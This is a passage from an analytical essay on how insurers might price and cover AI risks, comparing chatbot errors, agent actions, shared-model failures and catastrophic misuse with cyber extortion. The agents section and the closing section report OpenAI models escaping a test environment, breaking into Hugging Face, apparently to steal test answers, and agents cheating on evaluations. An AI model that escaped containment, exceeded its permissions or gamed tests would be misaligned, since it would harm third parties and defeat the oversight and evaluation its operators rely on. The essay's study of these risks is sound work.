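An insurer can measure part of this risk without claims data. If the distributor's chatbot gets 2% of 2,000 test questions wrong, its true error rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%. A cyber insurer can't test a gang this way. But the chatbot's insurer also needs to know how many wrong answers lead to a claim. Suppose the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a year, of which 1,000 are wrong, and a claim costs $3,000. The yearly cost is $60,000 if one wrong answer in 50 leads to a claim and $3,000 if one in 1,000 does, and only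 a record of claims can narrow that range.

The distributor will usually bear the loss itself. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other model makers offer similar terms. A distributor that pays $6,000 a year for its model could usually recover at most $6,000. The exception is claims over copyright or similar rights, against which several model makers protect their customers.

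#### Losses caused by an AI agent

An AI agent can place orders, send money and change files. Suppose the distributor's agent can place 30 orders a day of up to $20,000 each without approval. If it malfunctions for two days before anyone notices, it could commit the distributor to $1.2 million of stock. Requiring approval for orders above $2,000 cuts that to $120,000. The insurer can work out the worst case from the agent's permissions, whereas in extortion the criminal decides how much damage to do.

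That holds only if the agent stays within its permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment where it was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* reports that the independent evaluator METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers misbehaved.

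The insurer Resilience found that AI agent incidents were not driving its losses through June 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026). CSIS warns that a cyber policy may not cover what a rogue agent does if the policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor.

#### One model that thousands of firms use

Suppose 4,000 of the insurer's 10,000 policyholders use the same AI model, and an update makes it give bad advice. If 10% of those firms then face claims averaging $100,000, the insurer owes $40 million, almost all of the $41.7 million it collects in premiums for the year.

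CSIS argues that the risk from a faulty AI model with many customers is worse than cyber risk because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. NotPetya and the MOVEit thefts show that cyber losses can also spread widely. A better reason is that a gang exploiting a shared flaw still has to attack each company, while a faulty model harms every customer with no further effort from anyone. However, each company must install a software patch itself, whereas a model's maker can withdraw a bad update for all its customers at once, though this doesn't undo advice they have already followed.

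#### Mass-casualty misuse

Insurers have no past events from which to estimate how often someone might use an AI model to help make a biological weapon. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors at insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS. That is about six years of global cyber insurance premiums. The attacker could not pay for the damage, and courts have not settled when a model's developer would have to.

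The table compares the four harms with extortion.

| Harm | Discovery | Data | Correlation | Size of loss | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Days or weeks, because the criminal announces it | Thousands of claims | High when victims share a flaw | Up to billions of dollars | The victim's own policy pays, whoever was at fault |
| Faulty chatbot advice | Minutes to years | Good tests, few claims | Low, unless firms share a model | Hundreds of dollars to over $100 million | Usually the firm that runs the chatbot |
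| AI agent's actions | Hours to weeks | A few dozen known incidents | Moderate | Limited by permissions, if the agent obeys them | Disputed between the firm and its supplier |
| Failure of a shared model | At once for an outage, months for subtle errors | Almost none | Very high | No clear limit | Each firm, with little recourse to the model's maker |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Days or weeks | None | Extreme, across many kinds of insurance | About $100 billion | The attacker, and perhaps the developer |

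### What existing policies cover

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND reviewed insurers' filings with US state regulators in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 16 September 2026). Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026) summarizes the results. Some insurers exclude AI losses and others explicitly cover them, but the largest group does neither. RAND identified these insurers by elimination, so it has no exact count of them.

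If the distributor's chatbot recommends the wrong part, and the machine it goes into injures a customer's worker, a general liability policy that doesn't mention AI might well pay, since it covers injuries. A standard generative-AI exclusion would probably remove that cover. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes model wording for US insurers, introduced such exclusions in January 2026 for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

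More than 60 US insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions (Phillips 2026, *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*). CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes 2026) counts 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August. Insurers don't always use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, says it has no plans to apply its own. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO wording.

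British insurers may be taking a different course. Some are adding express AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

One widely cited grid makes the gaps in cover look larger than they are. The Geneva Association adapted it from the broker Aon, and it crosses 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But nobody expects an employment policy to cover patent infringement, and a company needs only one policy to respond to each risk, so a fairer test is whether any of the eight covers it at all.

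In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms thought their policies already covered generative AI. If most insurers neither explicitly include nor exclude it, many of those firms will find out whether they are covered only after a loss.

### AI policies on sale

Policies that expressly cover AI losses differ mainly in what makes them pay.

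| Seller | What triggers payment | Published limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The model performs below an agreed level | Varies by contract |
| Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's | Legal claims and costs from errors, false answers or breaches of regulation | $25 million |
| AIUC | Losses from an agent's false answers, copyright breaches or data leaks | $50 million |

Munich Re has sold its aiSure product since 2018. Suppose a software company guarantees that its tool will match parts to machines with at most 2% errors, and the actual rate is 5% over 40,000 orders. If each wrong part costs $50 to replace, the 1,200 extra errors cost $60,000, which a policy of this kind would reimburse without anyone having to sue or prove negligence. The insurer can price the policy largely from test results, which explains why this product appeared years before the others.

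The other two involve harder questions, such as whether a customer relied on a false answer and what that cost. AIUC sells cover only to companies whose agents pass its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. Its customers include the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

These limits are small compared with the largest claims. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

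Insurers also seem to cover the harms they can measure rather than the most frequent ones. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared insurers' public offers with 3,054 reported AI incidents. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent harm. The data may understate gradual decline, because few people would report it as an incident.

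In the records RAND examined, 60% of 249 generative-AI lawsuits concerned copyright or how developers trained their models, while 84% of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. An underwriter who priced the distributor's chatbot from either set would mostly be pricing risks that other companies face.

### Lessons from cyber insurance

The best-supported lesson is to state expressly what a policy covers. Property insurers paid NotPetya claims they had not priced, and the same could happen with AI. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in policies that were not designed for them. Policies that don't mention a risk can hurt buyers just as badly. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands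 of claims about social media addiction.

Phillips points out that a broadly worded exclusion lets an insurer contest a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. A better clause would state which losses it excludes and how much AI must have contributed to a loss for the exclusion to apply.

Insurers should also record the cause of each claim from the first policy they sell, because cyber insurers seldom noted AI's role and now struggle to estimate it. Allianz's four categories are a reasonable start: losses that AI causes directly, losses from the way a company governs or describes its AI, losses that AI accelerates, and losses that grow because a company depends on AI. As an example of the last category, Hinton describes a retailer whose staff had to work on paper after an outage stopped the platform on which its AI forecast demand and ran its warehouses.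 Allianz attributes the size of the loss more to that dependence than to the outage, but a claim recorded only as an "outage" would not show this.

For chatbots and agents, the file should also record the model and version, whether a person checked the output, and the dates of the error and its discovery. Actuaries can use the gap between those dates to estimate how many claims have yet to arrive.

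At first, no single insurer will have enough records. AIUC's report proposes a voluntary national database modelled on one NASA has run for US aviation since 1976. Pilots send NASA tens of thousands of near-miss reports each year because the scheme removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties. Companies might report an AI agent's mistakes on similar terms. CSIS adds that companies would need a legal duty to report severe incidents, since some will never volunteer them.

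Before selling widely, an insurer should find out which AI models its customers use. It will have to ask them, because scans reveal too little about how a company uses AI. Cyber insurers mostly sold widely first, and in May 2026 several in Britain still had trouble identifying their customers' suppliers. If a bad update to a model would cause claims of $50,000 each at a fifth of the firms that use it, an insurer prepared to lose $10 million on one failure should cover no more than 1,000 firms that use that model.

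Insurers should update prices more than once a year because a supplier can replace a model halfway through a policy. If an update doubled the distributor's error rate after three months, its chatbot would give about 1,750 wrong answers over the year instead of 1,000, and the premium would be far too low. Munich Re's premiums rise with the volume of use, and its customers report regularly, so it can see such a change during the contract.

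The last lesson is to test whether insurance changes behaviour. Comparing insured and uninsured firms can mislead because the two groups differ in other ways, as the Dutch ransomware data showed. An AI insurer could avoid this problem by offering free monitoring to half its customers, chosen at random. If 5% of the firms not offered monitoring had a claim each year, the insurer would need about 900 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%.

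### Can insurers act as regulators of AI?

Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, argues in Fortune (2025) that government rules are hard to get right, that AI companies are retreating from voluntary promises, and that insurance can align their incentives instead. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to demand safer practice. In 1896 fire insurers founded the body that still writes America's main fire codes, and car insurers have funded an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

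Cyber insurers have a weaker record. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, the academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security. The insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them unevenly, and arguably helped to finance the gangs through ransom payments.

After the losses of 2020 and 2021, when cover was scarce, insurers were able to make multi-factor authentication a normal condition of cover. Since prices began to fall, customers have been able to look for an insurer that requires less of them. An AI insurer that requires quarterly tests will face the same pressure to relax its terms once a rival offers the same limit without the tests.

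Discounts alone are too small to change much. Good security saved the distributor about $1,420 a year on its cyber premium, which would pay for very little security work. Insurance has more influence when somebody else requires it. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Since nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured ships, the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Kvist hopes corporate customers will act like the ports by demanding AIUC-1 certificates from AI suppliers, as many already demand SOC 2 security certificates.

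CSIS fears the opposite problem, that insurers are already regulating AI by refusing to cover it, and that companies will stop using AI they can't insure. Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that companies will stop, because it covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses and companies still use computers. A small supplier could still lose business if its customers require proof of insurance.

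Independent verifiers, rather than insurers, could check AI systems. A Connecticut law lets the state license up to five verifiers from July 2027, and a company that passes could use the result as evidence if sued. CSIS recommends this model, though Fathom, the group that developed it, sponsored the CSIS research. Insurers would get reports they could not afford to produce for each customer, but the scheme is voluntary, so the riskiest firms may not take part.

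### Compulsory cover and state insurance

A company can't lose more than it owns. If a start-up with $20 million of assets could cause $1 billion of harm, it could pay for only 2% of that harm after a lawsuit, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. This is the main argument for compulsory insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes such insurance for certain uses of AI. It also proposes strict liability for some harms, which means a company must pay even without proof of fault. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants governments to require AI developers to have insurance, as they do nuclear operators.

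Massachusetts introduced compulsory car insurance in 1927. Such cover works well because crashes are frequent, limited in cost and mostly independent, so insurers can price them. Requiring everyone to buy also keeps insurers from ending up with only the riskiest customers. It would be reasonable to extend compulsory cover to AI agents that make payments or drive vehicles, once insurers have some claims data.

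For mass-casualty misuse, the amount of cover that insurers can sell would limit the rule. If the law required $100 billion of cover, nobody could buy it, and the law would amount to a ban. If it required only the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly obtained, the insurance would pay for 0.3% of $100 billion in damage. The insurer would still want to make a catastrophe less likely, but it would owe the same amount whether the damage was $1 billion or $100 billion.

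Governments have usually stepped in when potential losses exceed what private insurers can cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US nuclear operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a shared second layer after an accident, and the government acts as a backstop. AIUC's report outlines a similar scheme for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe would leave the government or the victims to bear $79.5 billion. Five developers sharing the pool equally would each owe $4 billion.

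In its report, AIUC prefers this design to the US terrorism programme, which it regards as a subsidy that weakens the incentive to prevent losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Members could inspect one another's safety work, which an outside insurer would struggle to do. But a mutual with five members would have very few firms to share a loss, and competitors may not want to show each other their models.

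The nuclear comparison is also limited because the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This objection is strong for the failure of a shared model, which would cause losses at thousands of firms with no obvious way to certify them as a single event. It is weaker for mass-casualty misuse, because only a few developers make the most capable models and a government could name them in the law.

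Other critics doubt the need. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already cover much of it and explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Their prediction is plausible for chatbots and perhaps for agents. Cyber insurance is a less reassuring precedent for the largest losses, since cyber insurers still exclude state attacks and infrastructure failures.

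A state guarantee would shift developers' worst losses to taxpayers and so give developers less reason to spend money preventing them, even if none has occurred yet. CSIS overlooks this when it replies that the guarantee would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it would never pay. Charging for the guarantee would reduce the problem, but the government would have to guess at the fee. China is expanding the state's role. In March 2026, four government bodies there issued guidelines calling for national risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies.

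### Where the comparison with extortion breaks down

Extortionists adapt to insurance, so an insurer has to consider how a gang would respond to each clause. Buying cover for a chatbot, by contrast, doesn't change the mistakes it makes.

Under Berkley's wording, a defendant could lose its insurance coverage if a complaint merely alleges the use of AI. An injured worker's lawyer wants the defendant to be able to pay, and so has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint. If many lawyers did so, court records and claims files would understate AI's part in losses.

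The larger difference is how long claims take to arrive. An extortion claim starts within days of the demand, while a person who followed bad medical or financial advice may sue years later. Suppose an insurer expects 100 claims from a year's chatbot policies, with 10 arriving in the first year and 30 in the second. If the true rate is 40% higher than it assumed, it will see 14 claims in the first year, which could easily be chance. The excess will be reasonably clear only after the second year, when 56 claims have arrived instead of 40, and by then the insurer will have sold another year of policies at the wrong price. Cyber insurers with the same number of claims could see the change within a year.

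Insurers can shorten the delay by covering only claims made during the policy year, whenever the error happened. Some AI insurance policies work this way, including one from the Chinese state insurer PICC. The price then depends on next year's lawsuits, which are easier to predict than lawsuits five years away. The risk for customers is then that an insurer that expects more lawsuits can refuse to renew the policy before they are filed.

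The law can also change after the insurer has set the price. RAND lists "legal shock" among the ways AI losses could accumulate. In a legal shock, a court ruling or enforcement action makes a common practice unlawful, and many companies face claims at once for what they have already done. Companies can patch a software flaw to stop a gang from using it again, but they can't undo years of past conduct. Insuring customers that use different model makers wouldn't help either, because the ruling would apply to customers regardless of whose model they used.

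AI agents may resemble extortionists more than chatbots do. Hugging Face believes OpenAI's agents broke into its systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. An insurer that sets an agent's premium by its test score gives the agent's maker a reason to train for the test, and some agents may cheat without anyone intending it. The insurer should also check logs of the agent's ordinary work and compare the agent's score with later claims.
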